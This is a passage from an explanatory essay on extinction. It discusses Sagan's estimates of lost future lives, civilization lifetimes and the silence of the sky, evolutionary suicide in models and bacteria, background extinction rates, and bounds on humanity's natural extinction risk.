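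Sagan took the figure of ten million years from biology. It describes how long species last when they die out naturally, and a mean lifetime of that length corresponds to 0.1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). He used this natural lifetime to show that a man-made extinction would be an exceptional loss. The reasoning is not circular, just as it is not circular for a court awarding damages for a wrongful death to estimate how long the victim would otherwise have lived from the ages at which ordinary people die.

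The estimate depends on how long the species would otherwise have survived, and species lifespans vary a great deal. With a lifespan of one million years instead of ten million, the total falls to 50 trillion people. Sagan's earlier work raises a more serious problem, because it implied that technological species do not have ordinary lifespans. A species that avoided one nuclear war would still face the risk of another, and if it had only another century to live, the loss would be about five billion people.

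His conclusion still holds because even a small chance of a very long future greatly raises the expected number of future people. In the example where 1% of civilizations last 100 million years, a new civilization has an expected future of about a million years, or 50 trillion people on Sagan's assumptions. His own mean of ten million years for technical civilizations brings the total back to 500 trillion. That mean matches the ten-million-year figure for ordinary species only by coincidence, since it averages many civilizations that die early with a few that last extremely long.

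### Extinction as the rule

In September 1985 Sagan gave a talk at a conference on the medical effects of nuclear war. The talk appeared the next year in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (Sagan 1986). He cited an international report on what would happen if every country had to live on its own farming, without imported fuel, fertilizer or seed. The Earth would then support about a tenth of its population. If people had to live as hunter-gatherers, it would support about 50 million. These figures left out deaths from the explosions, fires, fallout, cold and disease.

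A population of fifty million would still not be extinction. Sagan said it was hard to be certain whether humans would go extinct, and that a group of biologists who had studied the question could not exclude it but had not said it was guaranteed. He then pointed to the fossil record, saying that extinction "is the rule, not the exception, for life on Earth".

People who call human extinction natural cite the same fact as a reason not to be surprised or distressed by it. Sagan used the fact to counter the feeling that something so large could not happen to us. It supports his point well enough, because so many past extinctions show that a species is not safe just because it is alive now. But it does not show that extinction is likely in any given century, because those extinctions are spread over billions of years.

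Sagan thought an asteroid or comet ten kilometres across had probably killed the dinosaurs by throwing fine particles into the atmosphere, which took a year or two to settle. The physical effects would have resembled those of a nuclear winter. The one major difference, he said, was that "the dinosaurs were not responsible for their own demise".

Sagan also doubted that people could keep dangerous machines under control for long. Space agencies' rockets still blew up, even though the agencies had every reason to avoid embarrassing failures. When the talk went to press in May 1986, he added that Soviet experts had put the chance of a reactor meltdown at one in 10,000 a year shortly before the accident at Chernobyl. One accident doesn't prove that estimate wrong, particularly as there were many reactors. But a civilization that has to last 100 million years needs a yearly risk of destroying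 itself far below one in 10,000.

People's response can make even a natural disaster deadlier. Sagan's example was Mount Pelée on Martinique, which rumbled and scattered ash for weeks in 1902 before it erupted. Scientists and others urged evacuation, but the authorities told everyone there was nothing to worry about. The eruption killed about 26,000 people in the port of St Pierre.

### The time of perils

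The phrase "time of perils" comes from Sagan's 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*. He imagines a progression that may have taken place on many worlds. Life arises, intelligent beings evolve, and they discover laws of nature that they can use to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit what they do and pass safely through the time of perils, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish.

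Most of this was already in the 1963 paper, including the reservation that intelligence helps survival only up to a point. That paper set a deadline of about a century, whereas *Pale Blue Dot* gives the period no fixed length and makes survival depend on choice as well as luck.

Sagan thought that every surviving civilization would have to settle other worlds, because impacts eventually threaten any planet. But the technology for deflecting asteroids away from a planet can also direct them towards it. Large impacts are so rare that Sagan feared the misuse of this technology more than the asteroids, at least while its builders were still divided into quarrelling nations. Technology that removes a natural risk may therefore raise the total risk for a while.

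This hope of safety conflicts with Schell's view that no generation can be free of the danger, because the knowledge remains. The two views are compatible only if people stop wanting to use what they know, or become able to prevent its use, and almost never lapse. A mean lifetime of 100 million years requires an average yearly risk of one in 100 million, or 0.01 E/MSY. Sagan's survivors would need a tenth of the yearly risk faced by the "successful species" of his 1983 article. Philosophers still dispute whether the risk from technology could fall that far.

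### A lifetime with no examples

Sagan acknowledged how little evidence he had. According to Shostak, he said at a 1971 conference that some terms of Drake's equation required scientists to extrapolate from one example, "and in the case of L, from no examples at all". Humanity doesn't count as an example of L because its lifetime is not over.

Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, said much the same about his own work. He explained that a single case gives an estimate of an average but no idea of the error, and that for L he did not have even one case. He now used a lifetime of 100,000 years, about fifteen times his 1961 figure, and called it "a free guess".

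A rough guess at L, the lifetime of a civilization, was enough for Sagan because he wanted to estimate the distance to the nearest one. That distance depends on the cube root of L, so an error of a factor of 1,000 in L changes the distance only tenfold. The same error matters more to a species estimating how long it will survive, because it could mean predicting a century instead of 100,000 years.

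The Cold War may have influenced these guesses more than astronomy did. *The Drake Equation at 60* reports that von Hoerner and other early supporters of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence thought as many as 99% of civilizations would destroy themselves before making contact. Published estimates of L, the length of time a civilization remains detectable, range over five orders of magnitude, according to a compilation that Shostak cites. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) models the history of the Galaxy but does not estimate the chance of self-annihilation. It tests several values instead, excluding 100% because humans still exist.

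Shermer disagrees that there is no data, and uses the durations of 60 past civilizations on Earth. But many people survived the fall of the Western Roman Empire, and other societies kept or recovered much of what the Romans knew. The empire's duration measures how long a political order lasted, not how long a species or its technology lasts.

No one has observed a technological species through to its end, so the claim that such species generally risk destroying themselves has to rest on a mechanism that would operate on any planet. Sotos (2018) proposes one in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Any evolved organism passes on information to its offspring, and no copying process is perfect, so every intelligent species will suffer from inherited diseases and want to cure them. The techniques that cure these diseases can also cause disease. Sotos therefore expects biotechnology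 and its dangers wherever there is technology.

His model uses E, the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P, the chance that each of them will do so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilization survives for y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. The median lifetime is then about 0.7 divided by E × P.

Sotos estimates that about two people could end civilization with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, civilization's median lifetime would be 350 years. For biotechnology, he counted nearly 180,000 people who each wrote at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them could end civilization but had only a one in 100 million chance of doing so each year, the median would still be about 390 years. As more people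 gain such an ability, each person's yearly chance of ending civilization has to fall in proportion to keep the total risk constant.

Sotos's model is a better argument than Sagan's analogy with growing up, because it does not depend on human aggression or Cold War politics. But its gloomiest result is built into its assumptions, because it holds E and P constant for ever, and under any constant risk every civilization eventually ends. Sagan claimed that the risk falls after a time of perils, which the basic model rules out. Sotos himself notes that better defences could greatly reduce E. His model also treats a civilization as ended once it can no longer communicate with other stars, but people could survive that loss.

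### The silence of the sky

Sagan believed that a few per cent of technological species survive, and that about a million civilizations exist as a result. Nobody has yet detected a signal from another civilization, which counts against there being so many survivors. Many writers take this silence as evidence that technological species destroy themselves, but it supports widespread self-destruction only if almost none escape.

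A chapter in Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), a translation of a 1969 Soviet collection, contains an early statement of this problem. If short lifetimes explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, every civilization must perish early in its technological development, before it does anything visible from afar. The chapter calls this a "monstrous determinism". Heppenheimer's *Toward Distant Suns* (1979) quotes the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who made the same objection to all explanations based on how aliens behave. They have to hold for every species at every stage of its history, because a single exception could spread across the Galaxy.

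A simpler explanation is that technological civilizations rarely arise. With Sagan's values for the first six terms, the Galaxy would contain just one civilization if the mean lifetime were ten years. Humans have had radio telescopes for much longer than that. So if we are alone, his values for those terms are probably far too high, and life, intelligence or technology arises much less often than he supposed.

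The physicists Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use the silence to set an upper limit on L. They assume that there are a million habitable Earth-like planets, each able to support life for about five billion years, and that each produces a technological civilization once. If these civilizations last L years on average, the number alive at one time is a million × L ÷ five billion. For that number to be no more than one, L can be at most 5,000 years. With that average, at most one civilization in 20,000 could last 100 million years, far fewer than Sagan's few per cent.

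The limit depends heavily on how many planets are assumed to be habitable and how many of those produce technology. Rahvar and Rouhani consider 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, and across that range the limit falls from 50,000 years to 500. If only one habitable planet in a thousand produces technology, the limit for a million planets rises to five million years. The silence constrains only the number of civilizations that arise multiplied by how long they last, not either one separately.

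Even on their optimistic assumptions, the observations don't really establish the 5,000-year figure. Rahvar and Rouhani explain that civilizations lasting between 5,000 and about 100,000 years could overlap and still fail to detect one another, because signals and ships take so long to cross the Galaxy. Only much longer lifetimes are hard to reconcile with the lack of detected signals. They present their figure as an upper bound, not a prediction, and allow that other civilizations may choose not to communicate.

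A civilization can also become undetectable without its species dying out. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) considers societies that collapse and recover, perhaps several times, and spend long periods with no detectable technology. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) notes that people have often given up some of their technology until conditions improved, although a severe enough catastrophe might make recovery impossible. Heppenheimer thought that societies could recover even if mines were exhausted, because survivors could dig up the ruins of cities. He calculated that one wrecked 50,000-ton ship would supply a country like 1830s Germany with all the cast steel it needed for a century. He also compared nuclear war to a forest fire from which the forest regrows, but he was writing before the research on nuclear winter.

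Other species may give up technology. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, whose work Kaplan's collection discusses, suggested that the phase of growing energy use and expansion into space is short and gives way to a different kind of development. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, argues that minds with perfect memory and communication would not need a technological civilization. In 1961, von Hoerner had put the chance of a civilization losing interest in science and technology at 20%. In Drake's equation, a civilization's lifetime ends when it gives up technology, even if the species survives.

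## Whether other species drive themselves extinct

Nobody has observed a second technological species, but biologists have studied many organisms that harm themselves without technology. Some bacteria poison their surroundings until they all die. In mathematical models, ordinary natural selection can also drive animals and plants to extinction.

### Why natural selection does not protect the species

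Natural selection can spread a trait that leaves every member of a population worse off once they all have it, because selection favours individuals that leave more offspring than their neighbours. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) quotes Darwin's claim that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself" as an example of a view that biologists gave up long ago.

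*Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) develops an example the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave in 1932, of trees competing for light. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light and shades them. As the average height rises, every tree puts more energy into wood and less into seeds, and may take longer to mature. The forest receives no more light than before, but a tree that stayed short would be shaded.

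Evolutionary suicide occurs when a viable population dies out because natural selection favours a trait that leaves it unable to survive. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review of the theory, presents this as an alternative to biologists' usual explanation of extinction, which is that the species failed to adapt to a change in its environment.

### A consumer that harvests too much

One of Parvinen and Dieckmann's models shows how this can happen. An animal, the consumer, lives on a single kind of food, which could be a plant. N is the density of the food, C is the density of consumers, and s is how intensively each consumer harvests. With the values that Parvinen and Dieckmann chose, the two densities change at these rates:

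Food: N × (18N ÷ (1 + N) − 1 − 8N) − sNC

Consumers: C × (0.9sN − 0.1 − 6C)

The term 18N ÷ (1 + N) is the birth rate of the food species, which falls towards zero when the species is scarce. This might happen to a plant if isolated individuals rarely got pollinated. Without consumers, the food settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if its density drops below 0.125. Consumers have more offspring when they harvest more or when food is plentiful, and they die faster when there are more of them.

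Suppose every consumer harvests at an intensity of 3. The food then settles at about 0.67 and the consumers at about 0.29, with birth and death rates both about 1.82. If a mutant appears that harvests at 3.1, its birth rate is about 1.88 while its death rate is the same as everyone else's, so its descendants multiply and take over. Food becomes scarcer and the advantage disappears, but a mutant that harvests at 3.2 would have a similar advantage over the new population. Harvesting more has no direct drawback for the individual in this model, so selection always favours it.

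Solving the equations for higher intensities gives the following densities. The last column shows a second, unstable balance point. If the densities fall too far below it, both species die out.

| Harvest intensity | Stable density of food | Stable density of consumers | Food at the unstable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
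| 5 | none | none | none |

As harvesting intensifies, the stable and unstable points move closer together, and they meet at an intensity of about 4.28. Beyond that, no stable population is possible. Even at 4.28, a mutant that harvests slightly more has more offspring than the others, so selection pushes harvesting past the limit, and the food and its consumers both disappear.

A species can also drive itself extinct by becoming too cautious. Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, describe the earliest known example, a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams of prey that feed less to avoid predators. When active prey are plentiful, most predators are busy eating what they have caught. As the prey become more timid, predators catch fewer of them and spend more time searching, which raises the danger to each prey animal and favours still more timidity. Births fall until the population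 crashes. The prey go extinct this way only if the predators have other food, because predators that depended on this prey alone would decline along with it.

### The condition for evolutionary suicide

Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, set out when natural selection can drive a population extinct. The transition to extinction must be discontinuous, meaning the stable population size drops suddenly to zero, rather than shrinking gradually, once an evolving trait passes a limit. Selection must also still be pushing the trait towards that limit when the population reaches it.

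The drop must be sudden. If the population shrank smoothly, few individuals would be left near the limit, so a mutant would have almost no competitors. It would spread only if its trait let it multiply in a nearly empty habitat, and traits further from the limit do that better. Selection would therefore move the population back from the limit. When the drop is sudden, many competitors remain at the limit, and a trait can spread by beating them even though it could not sustain a population of its own.

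Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception among infectious diseases. Sexually transmitted infections can keep spreading even when their hosts are rare, because mates seek each other out. In their models, such a pathogen can evolve in a way that gradually reduces the host population, and therefore its own, to zero.

Outside such cases, the condition means that a population can be large shortly before it disappears. In the harvesting model, the consumer population at the limit is still about 60% of its size at an intensity of 3. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg contrasts this with species that die out by a different mechanism, becoming rarer and rarer before they vanish.

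These are models, and it is hard to tell how often wild species die out this way. Fossils show that a species disappeared but seldom show whether its own adaptations caused it. Parvinen and Dieckmann think that evolutionary suicide may be fairly common. If so, the background extinction rate already includes it. They also list things that can prevent it. The trait could stop increasing if harvesting reduces an animal's own survival or reproduction, and animals that live among close relatives may evolve to be more cooperative.

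A harmful trait can also contribute to extinction without being enough to cause it alone. In *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues modelled a species whose members fight over breeding sites. On its own, the species evolved to put about 9% of its energy into fighting, which had only a minor effect on its numbers. When it competed with a similar species that did not fight, it died out. In a larger simulation with many species, those with the strongest incentive to fight tended to disappear, and the survivors were much less selfish.

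This may help explain why self-destructive species are not more obvious in nature. But it eliminates species after they have evolved the harmful trait, so it doesn't ensure that a species with a new harmful trait will survive. Rankin and colleagues mention the giant antlers of the extinct Irish elk as a possible example, but call the connection far from certain.

### Bacteria that poison themselves

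Laboratory evidence is much stronger. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1% glucose. The bacteria released acids as they fed on the glucose, lowering the pH of the liquid from 7 to about 4, which is too acidic for them. After 24 hours, the researchers could find no living cells.

The researchers tested whether the acid was responsible by adding different amounts of phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. With 10 millimoles per litre, all the bacteria died. With 14 they died more slowly, and with 100 they survived. At 26, populations that started dense died within a day, while those that started sparse grew.

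Bacteria given less sugar survived because they multiplied less and made less acid. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt also saved the population, although high doses killed it.

Ratzke and colleagues then looked at 119 strains of soil bacteria and tested the ones that changed the pH most. Of the 21 strains in their chart, five died with little buffer and grew with more. They conclude that such self-destruction is common, since it affected about a quarter of the strains tested. But they had picked the strains most likely to show it, and five is only about 4% of the original 119. Bacteria can also die out by making their surroundings too alkaline. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that this happens to *Pseudomonas veronii* unless there is enough buffer.

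The experiment shows that organisms can wipe out their own population by changing their environment, but it does not show a whole species doing so. The bacteria lived in a small, well-mixed container with nowhere to escape to, and others from the same stock survived elsewhere. The conditions were partly realistic, since soil can hold as many bacteria and resists changes in pH slightly less than the researchers' liquid did. But soil also has many separate pockets, and Ratzke and colleagues say it is still unknown how often populations wipe themselves out this way in nature.

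Ratzke and colleagues did not observe evolutionary suicide either. The bacteria already produced too much acid when the experiment began, so no new trait had to spread. The researchers speculate that this trait had evolved earlier, because a bacterium that uses sugar quickly does better than one that uses it slowly, even though slower use would benefit the others.

Normal strains of several *Burkholderia* species use chemical signals to detect crowding and change their metabolism in time to avoid poisoning themselves, while mutants that lack the signals die. Mass death also does not always lead to extinction. *Oscillations in continuous culture populations of Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Cornejo, Rozen and colleagues, 2008) reports populations that repeatedly fell by a factor of up to 100,000 and then recovered.

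### Cheating strains of *Myxococcus*

In experiments on another soil bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, a harmful trait did spread. When these bacteria starve, tens of thousands gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some turn into hardy spores. They coordinate this by exchanging chemical signals. Biologists call mutants that fail to make a necessary signal "cheaters". Cheaters produce few or no spores on their own, but among normal bacteria they respond to the others' signals and produce more than their share.

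*Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2003) tested what happens when such strains compete over several generations of spores. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a web page about the experiment, the researchers mixed each of three cheater strains with normal bacteria, so that cheaters made up 1% of the population at the start. The mixtures then went through five cycles, each with growth in a rich broth and then five days of starvation.

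Some cheaters persisted alongside the normal bacteria. Others became so common that too few bacteria were left to make the signal, and the population crashed. In some of these crashes only the cheaters died out, and in others the whole population did.

This is closer to evolutionary suicide than the acid experiment, because selection favoured the cheaters until the population could no longer sustain itself. But the researchers had supplied the cheaters, and again only laboratory populations died out. In nature, a group of normal bacteria a short distance away would be unaffected. The rich broth may also have increased the cheaters' advantage. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* found that cheaters generally had a smaller advantage, or none, if the bacteria had previously grown with few nutrients.

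Wild bacteria can also destroy a shared population. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) starved nine spore-forming strains of *Myxococcus* from widely separated places together in every possible pair. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other, and some mixed populations died out.

Evolution sometimes prevented extinction. During the 2003 experiment, one cheater mutated into a new strain that could make spores by itself and that its cheating parent could not exploit. The researchers named it Phoenix. A population can survive this way only if the right mutation appears before the last cell dies.

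### Reindeer, oxygen and the Medea hypothesis

Larger animals can also ruin their own food supply. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, where they had plenty of lichen and no predators. The biologist David Klein counted about 6,000 in 1963. By then they had eaten most of the lichen, and after a severe winter 42 were left. Only one was male, and he probably could not breed, so the herd eventually died out.

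Ecologists call it overshoot when a population grows beyond what its environment can support and then falls. Ratzke and colleagues note that such populations usually recover at a lower level. The St Matthew reindeer herd did not, but bad weather and the loss of nearly all the males played a part. People had also brought the reindeer there. The species was never in danger, since many more reindeer lived on the mainland.

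Cyanobacteria are microbes that release oxygen when they use sunlight to make food. About 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. It was poisonous to many other microbes, which had evolved without it. In 2005 the geobiologist Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that the oxygen also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the Earth warm, which helped to bring on a global ice age. Nobody knows how many kinds of organism died out, because microbes leave few fossils.

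But cyanobacteria survived and are still abundant. The harm their oxygen caused is more like the damage a newly arrived species does to others than like self-extinction. Their case does show that organisms can transform the whole Earth without technology.

The palaeontologist Peter Ward made such episodes part of a general theory in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the woman in Greek myth who killed her own children. He argued that life tends to make the Earth less habitable, in opposition to the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, in which living things help to keep it habitable. He cited the rise of oxygen, several ice ages, and mass extinctions in which bacteria may have filled the oceans with poisonous hydrogen sulphide.

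Critics reply that life would be unlikely to have lasted more than 3.5 billion years if it were strongly self-destructive. Its survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if life had ended. A better objection is that some of Ward's disasters had causes outside life. Huge volcanic eruptions probably set off the worst mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, even if bacteria made it deadlier.

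Even if Ward's hypothesis were true, it would be of limited help in determining whether a species can drive itself extinct. Ward treats life as a single whole, so he can count one group of organisms killing another as self-destruction, a standard that would also include a fox eating a rabbit.

### How the human case differs

| Case | Global reach | Speed | Foresight | Ability to refrain | What died out |
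|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paenibacillus* | No | One day | No | No | Laboratory populations |
| *Myxococcus* | No | A few cycles of growth and starvation | No | No, though a resistant strain can evolve | Some laboratory populations |
| St Matthew reindeer | No | About 20 years to the crash | No | No | One herd |
| Cyanobacteria | Yes | Probably millions of years | No | No | Other microbes, but not cyanobacteria |
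| Humans | Yes | From hours for a nuclear attack to centuries for climate change | Yes | Yes, if enough people cooperate | Nothing so far, but potentially the whole species |

*Paenibacillus* can destroy itself in a day, and cyanobacteria affected the whole planet long before humans did, so neither speed nor global reach sets humans apart. But no organism in the table has both changed the whole planet and died out as a result.

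A species whose members all live in one place can drive itself extinct through local damage alone. If a fish species lived only in one lake and ate all the food there, it would go extinct, and biologists might never learn why. Humans live on every continent and under very different conditions, so anything that killed all of us would have to work almost everywhere. Self-extinction is therefore harder for humans than for a species with one small population.

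Foresight is a clearer difference, although it may not help much. In *Consumed to death*, Ratzke and Denk compare their bacteria with people who pollute despite knowing the consequences will be bad. They suggest that the short-term benefit to the individual wins in both cases. The similarity is real, but bacteria cannot learn what their acid will do. People can discover a danger before it kills them, and governments acted on such a discovery when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

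The same example shows that people can act together to restrain themselves. *Burkholderia* also limits the damage it does, but through a mechanism that took many generations to evolve. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that natural populations cannot use regulation to escape evolutionary suicide. Humans can make a rule within a few years, even for a danger no one has faced before, though they often fail to agree on one or to keep it.

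Humans are therefore not the only species that can destroy itself, at least at the level of a single population. No one knows whether any other species has wiped itself out completely, but the models give no reason to think it impossible. Schell's narrower claim, that human extinction would be the first to result from a "deliberate action" by the species that died, is still roughly right. As far as anyone knows, only humans can foresee their own extinction and decide to act differently, which makes them responsible for the outcome in a way that bacteria and reindeer are not.

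## The natural rate of extinction, for species and for humans

Sagan took ten million years as the typical lifespan of a successful species. Published extinction rates for mammals imply average lifespans from half a million to more than 40 million years. Most of that spread comes from differences in method. The length of time humans have already survived provides separate evidence, because it limits how high our natural risk of extinction can be.

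### Fossils and family trees

Palaeontologists estimate background rates by dividing the past into long intervals and counting the species that vanish in each. If 200 species are present in an interval of a million years and 80 of them never appear again, the rate is roughly 0.4 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). Barnosky and colleagues found an average of 1.8 E/MSY for fossil mammals, and they cite other researchers' estimate of 0.4, which used a different technique.

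Fossils can make the natural extinction rate look too high or too low. The last individual to leave a fossil almost always lived before its species died out, which makes species' lifespans look too short and the rate too high. But species with very small ranges seldom leave fossils and are among the most likely to disappear, so their absence makes the rate look too low. Barnosky and colleagues say their method maximizes the rate estimated from fossils, which suited their aim of testing whether modern losses exceed even a high estimate of the natural rate.

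Many researchers count genera or families instead of species because they are easier to identify from a few bones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote a rate of 0.165 extinctions per million genus-years for mammals. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* points out that such rates understate how often species die out, because a genus survives until its last species is gone.

The measured extinction rate also depends on the length of the interval. A background rate is a long-run average, and few short periods resemble it. Among the 5,570 mammal species that Barnosky and colleagues counted, one extinction in a single year gives a rate of 180 E/MSY, and a year with none gives zero. In intervals shorter than a thousand years, they most often found a rate of zero, but the highest rate for a single year in the past thousand was 693 E/MSY.

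Biologists can also estimate extinction rates from living species alone. They compare DNA to build a family tree and work out when its branches split. The newest branches have had less time to die out than older ones, so past extinction shows up as a surplus of recent branches. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report rates from this method of 0.023 E/MSY for mammals and 0.219 to 0.359 E/MSY for primates. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) uses several kinds of evidence to argue that the usual benchmark of 1 E/MSY is much too high.

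Some biologists distrust extinction rates estimated from family trees. If new species have formed more slowly recently, the tree will have fewer recent branches, and extinction will look rare even if it was common.

A species' mean lifespan is a million years divided by its extinction rate per million years. The risk per century is about 100 times the yearly risk.

| Group and method | E/MSY | Mean lifespan | Risk per century |
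|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals, fossils (Barnosky and colleagues) | 1.8 | 560,000 years | 1 in 5,600 |
| Mammals, fossils (other technique) | 0.4 | 2.5 million years | 1 in 25,000 |
| Primates, family trees | 0.219 to 0.359 | 2.8 to 4.6 million years | 1 in 46,000 to 1 in 28,000 |
| Mammals, family trees | 0.023 | 43 million years | 1 in 430,000 |

A mean lifespan of 43 million years seems implausibly long. At that rate, almost a third of the mammal species alive 50 million years ago would still exist, yet no living mammal species has fossils nearly that old. The discrepancy arises partly because the two methods count different events.

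### Species that turn into other species

Pseudoextinction is the end of a species that has evolved into another one. Suppose the teeth of a small mammal get steadily larger from one layer of rock to the next. At some point a palaeontologist will give the later animals a new name, and the old species will disappear from the record even though no population died out. This counts as an extinction in the fossil record but not in a family tree built from DNA, where the branch continues.

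Fossil rates should therefore be higher than family-tree rates even if both methods were error-free. But pseudoextinction can hardly account for the whole difference, because to bring 1.8 down to 0.023 it would have to explain almost 99% of the disappearances in the mammal fossil record.

Extinction rates estimated from fossils overstate the risk that humans will die out without successors, because they also include species that gradually evolved into new ones. Greaves sees no cause for concern in that kind of change.

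### Van Valen's law of constant extinction

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published what he called a new evolutionary law. He had collected the geological lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017) reports that he hoped to show that a group's risk of extinction rises with its age, but found that it does not.

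Van Valen treated all the species in a group as if they had begun at the same moment, and plotted the share still alive at each age on a logarithmic scale. If 1,000 species fall to 500 after a million years, to 250 after two million and to 125 after three, the plot is a straight line, which means the risk of extinction is the same at every age. Van Valen's plots were close to straight, whereas a plot of human survival would bend downwards, because old people die at a higher rate than young adults.

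Van Valen gave the mathematics in a 1979 follow-up, *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*. The share of species in a group that survive to age x is exp(−ax), where a is the group's constant extinction rate, and the expected remaining life is 1/a at any age. Rates differ between groups, but within a group of ecologically similar species, one that has existed for ten million years has the same expected remaining life as one that has just appeared.

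Van Valen explained the pattern with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A species that adapts well gains only a temporary advantage, because its competitors, predators and parasites are adapting too.

If the law is right, it supports Schell's point that a species does not age as a body does.

Researchers have tested the law many times, with mixed results. The palaeontologist David Raup showed in 1975 that it could not hold at every level of classification. If species die out at a constant rate, genera and families should not, because a genus that has accumulated twenty species is much less likely to die out than one that has just formed. A line that looks straight can also come from combining groups with different extinction rates. Van Valen found in simulations that this often happens when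 the rates differ by a factor of less than about three.

Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, carried out what she believed was the first systematic species-level test in mammals of whether extinction risk stays constant as a species ages. Constant risk fitted best in all six orders with the most fossils, including rodents, carnivores and primates. Among sharks and rays, however, species less than four million years old are significantly more likely to die out than older ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Young Shark Species More Vulnerable to Extinction*.

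The effect of age on extinction risk can also vary between periods. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age had no effect among insects in stable periods, but that older lineages were at much higher risk during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* similarly reports that older dinosaur species were more likely to go extinct during the group's last ten million years.

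Where older groups do survive better, this may be because the fragile ones have already died out, rather than because of age itself. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) simulated the history of marine genera, giving each one a fixed toughness at birth. At every extinction, the simulation multiplied toughness by a random luck factor and removed the genera with the lowest scores. Fragile genera went first, so the older survivors were mostly tough. The simulated survival rates closely matched the fossil ones, with a correlation of 0.95. Letting toughness grow with age improved the fit only marginally.

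Hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives, may be an exception among mammals. Žliobaitė found that a hominin species' risk of extinction seems to rise the longer it has existed. She cautions that there are few fossils, and that the pattern may arise because researchers are too eager to name new species. It weakens but does not vanish when she uses a more conservative list of species. If the pattern is real, having survived a long time would be somewhat less reassuring for humans than for other mammals.

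### The bound from human survival

An average for mammals is only a rough guide to humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our varied diet, wide range and large numbers should reduce our risk, but that large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, may leave some hazards out. They therefore started from the fact that humans have survived, which is evidence about all natural hazards, including unidentified ones.

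If the chance of natural extinction is a constant m per year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−mt). Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. If m were one in 1,000, our chance of lasting that long would have been exp(−200), which is effectively zero, so we can rule that rate out. If m were one in a million, the chance would have been 82%, so our survival gives us no reason to doubt that rate.

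The bound depends on how improbable our survival may be before we reject a rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use relative likelihood, which compares the chance of surviving at a given rate with the chance at a very low one, one in 100 million per year. At the low rate survival is nearly certain, so the relative likelihood is almost exactly exp(−mt). Setting it to one in a million gives

exp(−200,000m) = 0.000001

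200,000m = 13.8

m = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 per year.

With a less demanding threshold of one in ten, 13.8 becomes 2.3 and the bound becomes 1 in 87,000. An earlier starting point lowers the bound in proportion.

| Starting point | Years survived | Highest yearly risk, one in ten | Highest yearly risk, one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
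| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. Over a century, an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 0.7%, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%.

The one-in-a-million threshold deserves much more trust than the one-in-ten threshold. It is hard to believe in a rate that gave us a one-in-a-million chance of being here, but people get one-in-ten luck every day, so our being here is only weak evidence against a rate that gave us those odds. A relative likelihood of one in ten also doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is so high, because that chance depends on how plausible the rate was before we looked at the record.

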